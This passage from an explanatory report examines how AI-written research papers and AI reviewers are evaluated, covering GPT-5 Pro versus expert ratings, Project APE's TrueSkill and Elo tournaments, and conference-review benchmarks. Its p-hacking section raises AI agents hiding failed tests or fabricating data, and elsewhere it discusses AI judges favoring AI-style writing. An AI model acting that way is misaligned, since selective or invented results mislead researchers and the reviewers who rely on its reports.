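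The two answers can differ a lot. Suppose a team carefully repeats a famous study and gets the same result. An evaluator might say that the paper should appear in a tier 4 journal because the finding matters, but will end up in tier 2 because editors prefer new results. Once a journal publishes the paper, we can check the prediction but not the judgment about where the paper should appear, because the editors may have been wrong. When a study of AI-written papers reports a single tier, readers need to know which question the graders were answering.

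The Unjournal has also used its expert ratings to test an AI grader. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and Zhang, 2025) reports a first pass in which OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro rated 47 ordinary research papers that experts had already evaluated. The model identified many of the same problems as the experts but gave higher ratings and narrower intervals. These results show how far to trust AI graders, but they don't measure the quality of AI-written papers.

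The April 2026 version has more papers and a stricter comparison. GPT-5 Pro received each paper in a single prompt, with instructions to ignore the authors' identities and write an assessment of about 1,000 words before scoring. It then gave both tier scores and rated the paper on seven criteria, including methods, evidence and overall quality. Each of these ratings was a percentile relative to recent serious research in the same area. The model rated 60 papers, 45 of which also had human ratings.

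The model's average rating for overall quality was 80.6, and the experts' was 74.2. To see whether the model ranked the papers in a similar order, Klotzbücher and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.43 between two human evaluators and 0.52 between the model and the average of the human evaluators. But an average of two people's ratings is less erratic than one person's, which tends to raise the correlation. After a correction for this, the model's figure was 0.44, almost the same as between two humans.

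This gives limited support to the paper's conclusion that GPT-5 Pro is about as useful as one more expert. The human figure comes from 37 papers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.66. The model also does worse on the Pearson correlation, which takes into account how far apart the ratings are as well as their order. Even without a correction, that correlation was 0.57 between humans and 0.34 between the model and the human average. The likely reason is that when experts rated a paper very low or very high, the model tended to give a rating nearer the middle. A grader like that may put papers in roughly the right order and still place a poor one several tiers too high.

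Agreement among the experts also depended on the question. Their rankings were fairly similar on evidence (0.40) but only weakly related on how far a paper advanced knowledge (0.18). On openness, which covers matters such as sharing data and code, their rankings were unrelated (−0.03), and the model rated papers 17 points lower than they did. If experts can't agree about a paper's contribution, their ratings aren't a reliable standard for checking the model's.

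Klotzbücher and colleagues note that GPT-5 Pro may have seen some of the papers or discussions of them in training, and that it rated each paper only once. They leave it to future work to check the human and AI tier predictions against the journals that eventually publish the papers. The two scales are designed to answer a better question than most tests, but their accuracy will be unknown until someone does this check.

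### Can AI graders recover a journal's rank?

A study of economics papers comes closer to such a check because it used papers whose journals were already known. The first version of the study, *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes, 2025), tested a single AI model on papers from top-, middle- and low-tier journals, along with AI-generated ones. The model told the journal tiers apart but struggled to distinguish good AI-generated papers from genuine top-tier work. The set included only three AI-generated papers, too few for a firm conclusion.

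A larger version by Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used 1,220 papers. Of these, 1,000 came from 100 journals in the RePEc ranking, which orders economics journals by measures such as citations. Another 100 came from ten unranked journals that charge authors to publish, and AI models wrote the other 120. The team removed the names of authors and journals, then asked four AI models to act as reviewers for a top-five journal. The models rated each paper three times on a scale from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). All four are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

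All four models gave higher average ratings to papers from higher-ranked journals, even within a single field such as finance. They seem to have relied at least partly on the papers' content. When Gemma, an open model from Google, saw 1% or less of each paper, its ratings were nearly the same for every journal. Once it could read half the text, its ratings clearly rose with journal rank.

A related experiment on 330 of the papers allows a more precise comparison. The team created 27 versions of each paper, one anonymous and the rest with a different author name or university attached. The first four rows of the table compare a paper's rating with the ratings of papers from the 25 top-ranked journals. The last four compare it with the rating of the same paper's anonymous version. All figures are points on the six-point scale.

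| | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 | LLaMA 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal ranked 26–50 | −0.30 | −0.42 | −0.40 | −0.13 |
| Journal ranked 51–75 | −0.30 | −0.35 | −0.49 | −0.09 |
| Journal ranked 76–100 | −0.47 | −0.61 | −0.58 | −0.27 |
| Unranked journal | −1.19 | −1.44 | −1.45 | −1.01 |
| Prominent male author | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Prominent female author | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
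| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Harvard | +0.24 | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.18 |

The models clearly separated ranked journals from unranked ones, and the top 25 from most of the rest, but they did much worse in the middle tiers. GPT-4o mini rated journals ranked 26–50 and 51–75 almost identically, and Claude and LLaMA slightly preferred the lower group. Ratings also varied a lot within each tier. GPT-4o mini's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.58 points across all papers, which is more than the difference between the top and bottom quarters of the ranked journals. If its ratings followed a bell curve, a random paper from the top quarter would get a higher rating than one from the bottom quarter only about 70% to 75% of the time. That is accurate enough to detect a difference between large groups of papers, but not to assign a single paper to a tier.

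The models' ratings were also far too high to be taken literally. LLaMA's average rating was 5.72 out of 6, and the models recommended rejecting fewer than 10% of the papers from ranked journals. By comparison, the top five journals together received more than 5,800 submissions in 2012 and published around 300 articles a year.

The bias towards famous authors was large compared with the effect of journal rank. For GPT-4o mini, a prominent man's name raised the rating by more than moving from a journal ranked 51–75 to one in the top 25. Prominent women's names helped too, but significantly less than men's in three of the four models. Invented names had much smaller effects. Claude showed no significant preference for prominent economists, but like the others it favored papers attributed to MIT. It also marked down papers attributed to Chulalongkorn University in Thailand. Anyone comparing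 AI-written papers with published ones therefore needs to remove names and universities from both sets, or the published papers may gain an advantage unrelated to their content.

The results for the AI-generated papers are harder to interpret. Gemma, Claude and LLaMA rated them about the same as papers from the lowest quarter of the ranked journals, or slightly lower. GPT-4o mini rated them about half a point above the top quarter. These comparisons adjust for length, because the AI-generated papers averaged only 1,427 words, while the papers as a whole averaged more than 12,000. Even the journal with the shortest articles averaged more than 5,000 words. The adjustment estimates how a much longer AI-generated paper might have scored, but the study contained few long AI-generated papers to support that estimate.

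The team also set out to make fake papers, whereas Camyla ran real experiments. A high rating for a fake paper is a mistake by the grader, so the study offers little evidence about how good AI research can be.

### Later tests with other yardsticks

Pataranutaporn and colleagues accept that some papers in top journals are weaker than papers in lesser ones, so a grader whose score doesn't match a journal's rank may sometimes be right. Thelwall (2025), an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, instead used departmental quality scores. He had ChatGPT score 107,212 journal articles from the United Kingdom five times each and compared the averages with the scores of the authors' departments. This avoids journal rank but has a similar weakness, because a department's average is the same for its best and worst articles.

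*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) summarizes this line of research and reports weak to moderate correlations between AI scores and measures of quality in some settings. AI scores tend to cluster in the middle and upper part of the scale and to be higher than human scores, much as in the economics studies. A score of 3.05 is therefore almost useless on its own, but informative if it puts an article in the top 10% of a set that the same model graded. For the same reason, Camyla's scores mean little without the scores of the 90 published papers.

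*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences (2026)* applies tiers at an earlier stage, to short research pitches extracted from published papers. For management research, experts sorted 19 journals into tiers by their own judgment. In other fields, such as economics, the researchers also checked each nominated journal against outside evidence, including citation measures and established journal lists. Each pitch received the tier of the journal that published its paper. A model that predicts these labels well could help researchers choose between ideas before running experiments. But the label also reflects how well the authors carried out the idea, which a pitch can't show.

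Results from one field may not carry over to another. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) reports a comparison across several disciplines in which the agreement between ChatGPT's quality scores and citations varied substantially by field. A grader that separates journal tiers well in economics would need to be tested on published medical imaging papers before anyone used it to assign AI-written papers in that field to tiers.

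## How do AI-written papers fare in direct comparison with published ones?

Instead of scoring papers on a scale, a grader can also compare two and pick the better one. Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), run by the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich, has used this method on about a thousand AI-written economics papers. In figures from April 2026, published papers won about 83% of their matches. But in another 2026 study, which gave AI agents and human economists the same task, the humans came last. Both relied entirely on AI judges, but they gave the agents different tasks and compared their output with very different human work.

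### How Project APE works

Most government policies are never rigorously evaluated, and the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott started the project to see whether AI could help. The main agent, Claude Code, chooses a question, downloads public data, writes the analysis code and drafts the paper. According to *Project APE*, an online summary of the team's methods, if the agent can't get the data it needs, it must switch to another question instead of making data up. Eleven models from seven companies rank ideas, review drafts, check code and judge the results.

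People had a small role at first. In February 2026 the Big Muddy Blog found that each paper's setup file recorded a user's choice of policy area, research method, modern or historical data, and appetite for risk. *HLER* (2026), which proposes a system that keeps people involved, notes that full automation risks hallucinated hypotheses and leaves few checks on whether a study is feasible. According to *Project APE* (2026), an entry in a catalog of research systems, the project's team warns against using the papers to make policy.

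Finished AI-written papers compete in a tournament against one another and against published papers. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) counts 43 published papers in the tournament, all from 2025 or 2026. Nine come from the *American Economic Review* (AER), one of the top five economics journals, and 34 from the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* (AEJ: Economic Policy), a leading specialist journal. The judge is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model. The team chose a judge from a different company than the one that makes the main agent because a model may favor its own writing.

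The judge is not told which paper is AI-written. It compares the two on novelty, policy relevance, execution, scope and identification strategy, which is the argument that a policy, rather than something else, caused the change in the data. It is instructed to reward credible methods, even when they find no effect, and questions that challenge conventional wisdom. It must penalize shallow analysis and failed placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, such as in the years before a policy began.

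The judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, so a judge that always picked the first paper would give each paper one win. Swapping the order doesn't correct for a preference for a particular style or method, because that preference stays the same in both orders.

### From wins to ratings

A paper that beats five weak opponents may be worse than one that loses narrowly to five strong ones, so the team converts wins into ratings. It uses TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players in online games. TrueSkill gives each paper an estimated quality, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. After a match, the winner's μ rises and the loser's falls, and both change more if the result is surprising. The uncertainty generally shrinks with more matches.

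TrueSkill assumes that luck affects every match. A paper performs at its true quality plus or minus a random amount, whose typical size is β, and the better performance wins. The probability that paper A beats paper B therefore depends on the difference between their estimated qualities, relative to all the luck and uncertainty involved. If we ignore draws, the formula is

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²)),

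where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. Under TrueSkill's usual settings, a new paper starts with μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, and β is 4.17. Suppose that A's estimate is 5 points higher than B's. If both papers have played so many matches that σ is close to zero, A's chance of winning is about 80%. If both still have their starting uncertainty, it is only about 65%.

The league table ranks papers by μ − 3σ, a cautious estimate of quality that is probably lower than the true value. A new paper starts at zero on this measure and can't reach the top after one lucky win. When a paper fails an integrity check, such as a scan for fabricated data or an attempt to rerun its code, the system adds "virtual losses" to its record, so the ratings don't depend only on the judge's choices.

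The project also publishes ratings from Elo, a simpler system that chess players use. Elo gives each paper a single number, R, with no measure of uncertainty:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two papers with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a paper rated 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. These chances depend only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every paper's rating would not change them.

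In February 2026 the project's home page reported that AI-written papers won 3.5% of their matches against human papers. To convert this into an Elo gap, we can rearrange the formula:

400 × log₁₀(0.965 / 0.035) = 400 × 1.44 ≈ 576 points.

Both systems assume that a single number can describe a paper's strength. This assumption fails if the judge prefers paper A to B, B to C and C to A, which could happen if each paper is strong on a different criterion. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such failures are possible in theory, but they found Elo consistently reliable in practice for ranking AI agents. However, they did not rank research papers, and another method clearly beat Elo on agents that play Atari games.

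### From 3.5% to 17%

By April, the AI-written papers seemed to do much better. Li reports that human papers won 82.9% of their matches, so the AI-written ones would have won about 17%. The same conversion gives a gap of about 274 Elo points, less than half the gap in February.

The change doesn't necessarily mean the papers improved. The judge in February was a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a new judge can change the win rate even if the papers stay the same. The collection of AI-written papers had also grown from 264 to more than 900.

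The 17% figure may also be too high. Human papers are sometimes matched against each other, and every such match produces one human win and one human loss. If Li's figure includes those matches, it understates how often human papers beat AI-written ones. In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) collected the ratings on April 13 and found an average Elo of 1743 for human papers and 1263 for AI-written ones. At those ratings, the average AI-written paper would beat the average human paper only about 6% of the time.

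The overall win rate is not 6% either, because the ratings vary widely. Suppose half of the AI-written papers trail the human ones by 280 points and the other half by 680. The average gap is still 480, but the better half would win about 17% of their matches and the worse half about 2%, so the overall rate would be more than 9%. Virtual losses may also pull the AI-written papers' ratings below what their real matches alone would produce. The safest conclusion is that the judge strongly preferred the published papers, and that a single win rate is a poor measure of progress between February and April.

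### Why the AI-written papers lose

Li examined whether the AI-written papers had worse ideas or weaker execution. Two models trained on past publication decisions graded the ideas, using a 120- to 150-word summary of each paper that omitted the results. The models estimated the probability that each idea belonged in the top tier of journals, which averaged 47.1% for human papers and 16.5% for AI-written ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite graded the execution of the full papers from 1 to 5, and the scores averaged 4.38 for human papers and 3.84 for AI-written ones.

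The gap was 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li attributes about 71% of the overall gap to ideas, but that percentage is just 2.23 divided by the sum of the two gaps, which assumes that ideas and execution matter equally in a match. In fact, execution scores correlated more strongly with a paper's tournament rank (0.40) than idea scores did (0.22), though this may be partly because the same model graded execution and judged the tournament. The gap in ideas may also have been widened because the idea graders learned to predict journals' decisions, and every human paper had already been accepted by a leading journal.

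The detailed comparisons are more convincing. AI-written papers did about as well as human ones on robustness checks, which test whether a result survives reasonable changes to the analysis, but much worse at explaining why a policy had its effect. They also relied heavily on difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. About 74% of the AI-written papers used this method, compared with 24% of the human ones. An agent that looks mainly for questions suited to it will miss many others.

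Only seven of the 912 AI-written papers, less than 1%, beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. This test is hard for human papers too, since only about a quarter of them would pass if the two scores were unrelated.

Zampa asked whether APE's papers do better on well-studied topics. He (like Li) had 41 human papers to work with, along with 981 AI-written ones. He collected 1.67 million abstracts of economics papers published since 2000 and used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers, so that abstracts on similar subjects have similar lists. For each tournament paper, he then found the 100 most similar abstracts and averaged

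exp((s − 1) / τ),

where s is the similarity between the two abstracts and τ controls how quickly the weight falls as they become less alike. With τ at 0.1, an identical abstract counts as 1, one with a similarity of 0.9 counts as 0.37, and one with a similarity of 0.7 counts as only 0.05. A high average means that many economists have written about nearly the same subject.

Among AI-written papers, an increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with a rating 45 Elo points higher (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). For human papers, the estimate was 11 points (interval −34 to 56). A 45-point advantage raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, so choosing a familiar topic would close little of the 480-point gap between AI-written and human papers.

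Zampa's preferred explanation is that agents write better papers when they can draw on many similar ones from their training. Another possible explanation is that the AI judge finds familiar topics more convincing. Zampa argues that the judge would then favor familiar topics in human papers too, and he found no clear sign of this. That evidence is weak, because the interval for the effect in human papers includes 45 points, the effect he found for AI-written ones. When he compared the two effects directly, the difference was statistically significant for the cautious TrueSkill score but not for Elo. Zampa calls the evidence suggestive.

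### Looking for p-hacking

A paper can also win a comparison because its results look stronger than they are. P-hacking means trying many versions of an analysis and reporting only the ones that reach statistical significance. Researchers usually call a result significant if data at least that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Someone who runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of getting at least one significant result. An agent can run 20 versions of an analysis in minutes, and a judge that reads only the finished paper can't see the versions left out of it.

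Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes a search for p-hacking in APE's work. The analyst used Claude Code to extract all 651 papers the project had produced by then and sent them to OpenAI for analysis. The analyst also examined the papers' rhetoric to learn how AI agents think people expect researchers to present such findings.

The usual test for p-hacking looks at many papers together. If researchers keep adjusting their analyses until they reach significance, too many results end up just past the threshold and too few fall just short of it. This pattern can reveal p-hacking across hundreds of papers but can't show which ones were p-hacked. The test also misses other kinds of selective reporting. APE instructs its judge to accept null results, which should reduce the advantage of p-hacking, but the judge also penalizes failed placebo tests. A paper that leaves out a failed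 test could therefore beat one that reports it.

APE publishes its code and its failures, so outsiders can look for discarded analyses directly. Another safeguard is to fix the analysis plan in advance. In August 2026, the economist Jason Furman built Paperwright, a system in which Claude writes and time-stamps its plan before it has any results. *AI-Generated Economics Papers* (Furman, 2026) presents five papers from the system, one of which found that new data centers had no detectable effect on household electricity prices. Furman warns that nobody has verified or reviewed the papers.

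### When AI reviewers ranked economists last

In a 2026 Federal Reserve working paper, the economist Serafin Grundl gave AI agents a task that 146 teams of human researchers had also done. *When AI Beats Economists* (2026), a blog post by RM Compare, which sells software for comparing students' work, describes the task. Participants estimated how full-time employment was affected by eligibility for DACA, a US program that offers protection from deportation and permission to work to some immigrants who arrived as children. They did this three times with the same data. First, they could design almost the whole study themselves. Then they had to follow a set research design but still made many decisions about the analysis. Finally, they also received a cleaned dataset and had little left to decide.

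The AI agents and the human teams reached similar median estimates, but the human teams produced more extreme estimates. The agents were more consistent, but that doesn't show they were more accurate, because they could all have made the same mistake and nobody knows the true effect.

Grundl then held a tournament with 300 groups, each containing one human submission and one from each of three AI agents. According to the excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, three AI reviewers each compared all 300 groups. The reviewers saw both the code and the write-up. On average, every reviewer ranked Codex with GPT-5.4 first, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex second, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 third and the humans last.

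Two of the three reviewers, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, judged work by agents built on the same models. Favoritism toward their own agents does not explain the ranking, because Opus 4.6 placed its own agent third, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no agent in the tournament, gave the same order. But all three reviewers could still favor the way AI models write and organize an analysis. An average rank is also weak evidence about the best human teams, because careless work by other teams could lower the human average even if the best ones beat every agent.

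Two differences between the studies make the contrast with APE less surprising. Grundl supplied the question and the data, so the agents did not need an original idea, which Li considers their greatest weakness. The human teams in Grundl's study were also answering a set question, while APE's reference papers came from researchers who chose their own questions and got the results into leading journals. An agent could easily do better than a typical team on an assigned analysis and still write a much weaker paper than those journals publish.

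### Can an AI judge compare human and AI work?

Neither tournament answers this question, because neither includes human verdicts on the same pairs. Yanagizawa-Drott's team planned to have people evaluate a sample of 1,000 papers, and the project had generated that many by mid-April. In May, Zampa was still recommending a check with human judges. The closest evidence from economics comes from Klotzbücher and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 Pro's rankings of papers matched experts' rankings about as closely as the experts' matched each other's. But they tested a different model, and it rated papers one at a time.

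In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for literature reviews, which summarize existing research on a topic. They asked 105 researchers to compare anonymous drafts on AI topics they knew well. The researchers made about 3,000 judgments. AI-written drafts won 23% of their matches against human-written ones, excluding matches without a clear winner. An AI judge, Qwen3 235B, then compared 500 of the pairs. The table shows the Elo ratings for overall usefulness.

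| Author of the draft | Rating from experts | Rating from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 | 2490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1286 | 2096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 | 1068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1117 | 1370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 761 |
| Qwen3 235B | 836 | 923 |
| Grok 4 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The experts ranked the human drafts first, while the AI judge ranked them eighth out of ten. The judge agreed closely with the experts about the AI systems, and without the human drafts the two columns have a Spearman correlation of 0.97. Its main failure was in comparing human work with AI work, the comparison that matters most for APE and Grundl.

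The study also shows why agreement between AI reviewers is weak evidence that they are right. On overall usefulness, Qwen3 agreed with another AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, about 75% of the time, but matched the experts' choices only 61% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 86% of the time, so differences in taste don't fully explain Qwen3's poor result. Grundl's three reviewers could likewise have agreed without being right.

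Zhao and colleagues improved the judge by giving it examples of earlier expert decisions and research suggestions from human drafts. By their measure, the correlation between its rankings and the experts' rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The original judge had a minimal prompt and ranked literature reviews rather than economics papers, so its bias may not carry over to other tournaments. APE's judge clearly doesn't always prefer AI-written text, but if it has a milder version of the same bias, its ratings understate the published papers' lead.

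If the judge recognizes a published paper, that could distort the ratings in the other direction. Removing the authors' names doesn't prevent this if the judge saw the paper during training, and economists often circulate drafts for years before publication. A judge that associates a paper with the AER might rate it higher for that reason. Researchers could test this with new human papers that have never appeared online.

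In a direct comparison, a judge that gives nearly every paper 5 or 6 out of 6 still has to choose a winner, and it can't become more generous over time. But the result depends heavily on which human papers are used. APE's come from just two journals and are far better than most economics research. Running thousands more matches against the same 43 papers would make the ratings more precise without making those papers more representative. Zampa suggests adding unpublished, rejected and lower-quality human papers, which would show how the agents compare with a wider range of economists.

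## How do AI reviewers score a paper, and do their scores match human decisions?

Developers can grade far more AI-written papers with an AI reviewer than they could send to a conference, because it doesn't take up volunteer reviewers' time. To check the scores, researchers usually run the AI reviewer on human-written papers and compare its verdicts with a conference's decisions. The best current models rank papers roughly as well as a single human reviewer does. Their absolute scores are much less reliable and can change completely when a company updates its model.

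### The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer

Yamada and colleagues built the Automated Reviewer on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. A program extracts the paper's text from its PDF, so the model doesn't see the figures. The prompt describes the model as "an AI researcher who is reviewing a paper" for a prestigious machine-learning venue, then provides the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines and the paper's text.

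The review form has fields for a summary, questions, limitations, any ethical concerns, scores and a verdict. *Hyperagents* (2026), which uses this reviewer as a baseline, reproduces the scoring scales. Criteria such as quality run from 1 (low) to 4 (very high), and the overall score runs from 1 (very strong reject) to 10 (award quality).

The system generates all five reviews from the same prompt, and they differ only because the model's output is partly random. The model then acts as area chair, with instructions to be "critical and cautious", find consensus and respect every reviewer's opinion. The prompt for this step contains the five reviews and the guidelines but not the paper, so the area chair can't catch a mistake that all five reviews share. The system also doesn't search the literature, so it has to judge novelty from what the model learned in training.

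Small changes to the prompt greatly affected the model's decisions. With the basic prompt and a single review, the model accepted 45% of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Telling it to reject if uncertain lowered that figure to 18%, but raised the share of ICLR-accepted papers it rejected from 15% to 41%. When told to accept if uncertain, it accepted 88% of the papers that ICLR had rejected. The team kept the basic prompt.

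### Why accuracy misleads

An AI reviewer can agree with a conference on most papers and still be useless, because most conferences reject most papers. Suppose a conference accepts 25 of 100 papers. Reviewer A rejects every paper without reading it and agrees with the conference on 75 of them, an accuracy of 75%. Reviewer B accepts 20 of the 25 accepted papers and 20 of the 75 rejected ones. It agrees with the conference on 20 acceptances and 55 rejections, so its accuracy is also 75%, even though it can tell accepted papers from rejected ones better than chance.

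Balanced accuracy distinguishes the two reviewers. It averages the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Reviewer A gets (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Reviewer B gets (80% + 73%) / 2 ≈ 77%.

Another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), uses scores instead of verdicts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. If two accepted papers score 7 and 5, and three rejected ones score 6, 4 and 3, the accepted paper has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the AI scores with the order of the human ratings.

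Adding three points to every score changes neither the AUC nor the rank correlation, even if it lifts every paper above the acceptance threshold. A reviewer can therefore rank papers sensibly and still make bad decisions about which to accept.

### The Automated Reviewer against ICLR decisions

Yamada and colleagues tested the finished system on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, and on a second set from 2025, which is later than the model's training data. For a human benchmark, they used the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers. They treated one committee's decisions as correct and graded the other's against them. The table also includes a reviewer that rejects every paper.

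| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | AUC | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second NeurIPS committee | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 45% | 17% |
| Always reject, 2017–2024 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0% | 100% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 52% | 17% |
| Always reject, 2025 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0% | 100% |

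The Automated Reviewer matches the second committee on balanced accuracy but makes the opposite kind of mistake. The second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer correctly identifies most accepted papers but also accepts about half of the rejected ones.

The Automated Reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a conference would accept a paper. At its 2025 acceptance rate, NeurIPS accepts about 245 of every 1,000 submissions and rejects the other 755. With the error rates from the 2025 test, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 203 of the 245 and about 393 of the 755, so only about a third of its acceptances would match the conference's. The share would be lower for an AI system that writes mostly weak papers.

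The paper also reports that the Automated Reviewer clearly beat humans on F1, which combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that are right with the share of accepted papers that it finds. The Automated Reviewer scored 0.62 on the older ICLR papers, and the human committee scored 0.49 on the NeurIPS papers. But F1 tends to be higher when accepted papers are more common, and they made up 35% of the older ICLR set and only 27% of the NeurIPS set. By the team's figures, random decisions score 0.47 on the older ICLR papers. A coin toss would score only about 0.35 on the NeurIPS papers. The Automated Reviewer therefore beat chance by 0.15, and the committee beat it by about 0.14, which is hardly a difference. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of papers differ.

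The team also ran the Automated Reviewer on the three papers it sent to the ICLR workshop. With its usual prompt, the reviewer rated all three below the bar for a conference. With a prompt rewritten for a workshop, the reviewer rated one above the bar, the same one the human reviewers had liked. This match is encouraging, but a random pick would have matched one time in three.

### The Stanford Agentic Reviewer

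The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which graded Camyla's full manuscripts, does search the literature. Its makers, Jiang and Ng, describe the process in an online overview, *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*. The system converts the PDF into plain formatted text, checks that it is an academic paper, and writes search queries about competing methods, related techniques and other work on the same problem. It then picks the most relevant matches on arXiv. For each one, it either uses the abstract or has a language model summarize the full text. Finally, it writes a review based on the submitted paper and these summaries.

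The language model rates the paper on seven dimensions: originality, the importance of the question, support for the claims, soundness of the experiments, clarity, value to other researchers, and how well the paper relates its work to earlier research. A linear regression then combines the seven ratings into a final score from 1 to 10. Jiang and Ng fitted the regression to human scores for 150 ICLR 2025 submissions and tested it on another 147. The overview does not name the model or give the regression weights.

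In the test, the rank correlation between the AI score and one human reviewer's score was 0.42, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. The AI score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.84 for a single human score. Jiang and Ng note that this comparison unfairly favors the human score because the area chair used it to make the decision.

The regression keeps the scores close to the human scale, but it also makes them reflect the preferences of ICLR reviewers in one year. The website shows a score only to users who choose ICLR as their target venue, and Jiang and Ng expect the reviews to be less accurate in fields that don't post their papers on arXiv. Camyla's medical imaging papers differ from the papers used to fit the regression.

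### Is intelligence the bottleneck?

In June 2026, Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested AIPR, a commercial reviewing system that Georgantas founded and runs. Here a model follows a rubric instruction of about 2,200 words and scores a paper from 0 to 100 on novelty, rigor, applicability, clarity and citations. In a second pass, it searches the literature and checks its earlier comments against the text. The overall score is

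(4 × novelty + 2 × rigor + 4 × applicability + 1 × clarity + 0.5 × citations) / 11.5.

Georgantas published the hypotheses and the analysis plan before comparing any score with an outcome. The sample was 300 submissions to ICLR 2026: 150 rejected papers, 100 accepted as posters and 50 chosen for talks. GPT-5.4-mini graded all of them, and the larger GPT-5.4 graded 100 of them. The small model had an AUC of 0.82 and a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average human rating. The large model had an AUC of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.60. ICLR had rejected 90% of the papers in the small model's lowest-scoring fifth and 18% of those in its highest-scoring fifth.

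These figures somewhat overstate how well the system performs. Papers chosen for talks made up a third of the accepted papers in the sample, far more than their real share, and they should be the easiest to tell apart from rejected ones. Among accepted papers alone, the rank correlation between the system's scores and human ratings was only 0.11. Georgantas therefore recommends using the score only to flag weak papers for a second look by a person.

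In a second test, which the title refers to, GPT-5.4 graded the same 100 papers with a prompt of about fifty words that asked for a score from 0 to 100 and a sentence or two of explanation. It reached an AUC of 0.80, which was 0.07 lower than AIPR's, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.01 to 0.16). Scores from the short prompt varied more when the same paper was graded again, with a typical standard deviation of 2.8 points, compared with 0.7 for AIPR. Georgantas concludes that the model already grades well enough for this task and that engineers should work on reliability.

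The second half of this conclusion is less convincing than the first. The reliability test covered ten papers, each regraded twice. Averaging 16 runs of the short prompt should cut its variation to about 2.8 / √16 = 0.7 points, if the runs are independent. AIPR's scores vary little partly because they fall within a narrow range. With a cutoff of 60, its production version accepted nearly every paper and had a balanced accuracy of 51%, while the short prompt reached 72%.

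Testing two models from one generation also can't easily rule out intelligence as a bottleneck. AIPR's worst mistakes were giving high scores to weak papers. Georgantas found that reviewers had often rejected these papers for contributing too little, or for a defect that shows up only when someone reruns an experiment or rederives a proof. Better judgment might help with the first group, but finding the defects in the second takes more than the manuscript.

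### The ceiling set by noisy decisions

No grader can match human decisions perfectly if the decisions are partly random. The NeurIPS experiments suggest a rough limit. Suppose that 25 of 100 papers deserve acceptance, and that a committee accepts 17 of them along with 8 of the other 75. Two such committees, making independent mistakes, would share about 12 of their 25 acceptances and disagree on about 25 papers, much like the real NeurIPS committees. A perfect grader, which accepts exactly the 25 deserving papers, would disagree with the first committee on 16 papers, giving it an accuracy of 84% and a balanced accuracy of about 79%. The second committee's balanced accuracy, measured against the first committee's decisions, would be about 66%.

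In this simple model, the Automated Reviewer's score of 66% is as good as another committee's and well short of perfect. But a score of 90% on a fair sample would not be good news, because an AI reviewer could reach it only by predicting both the committee's mistakes and its good decisions.

Scores have a ceiling too. If r is the correlation between two reviewers of the same paper, the reliability of the average of k reviewers is

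k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

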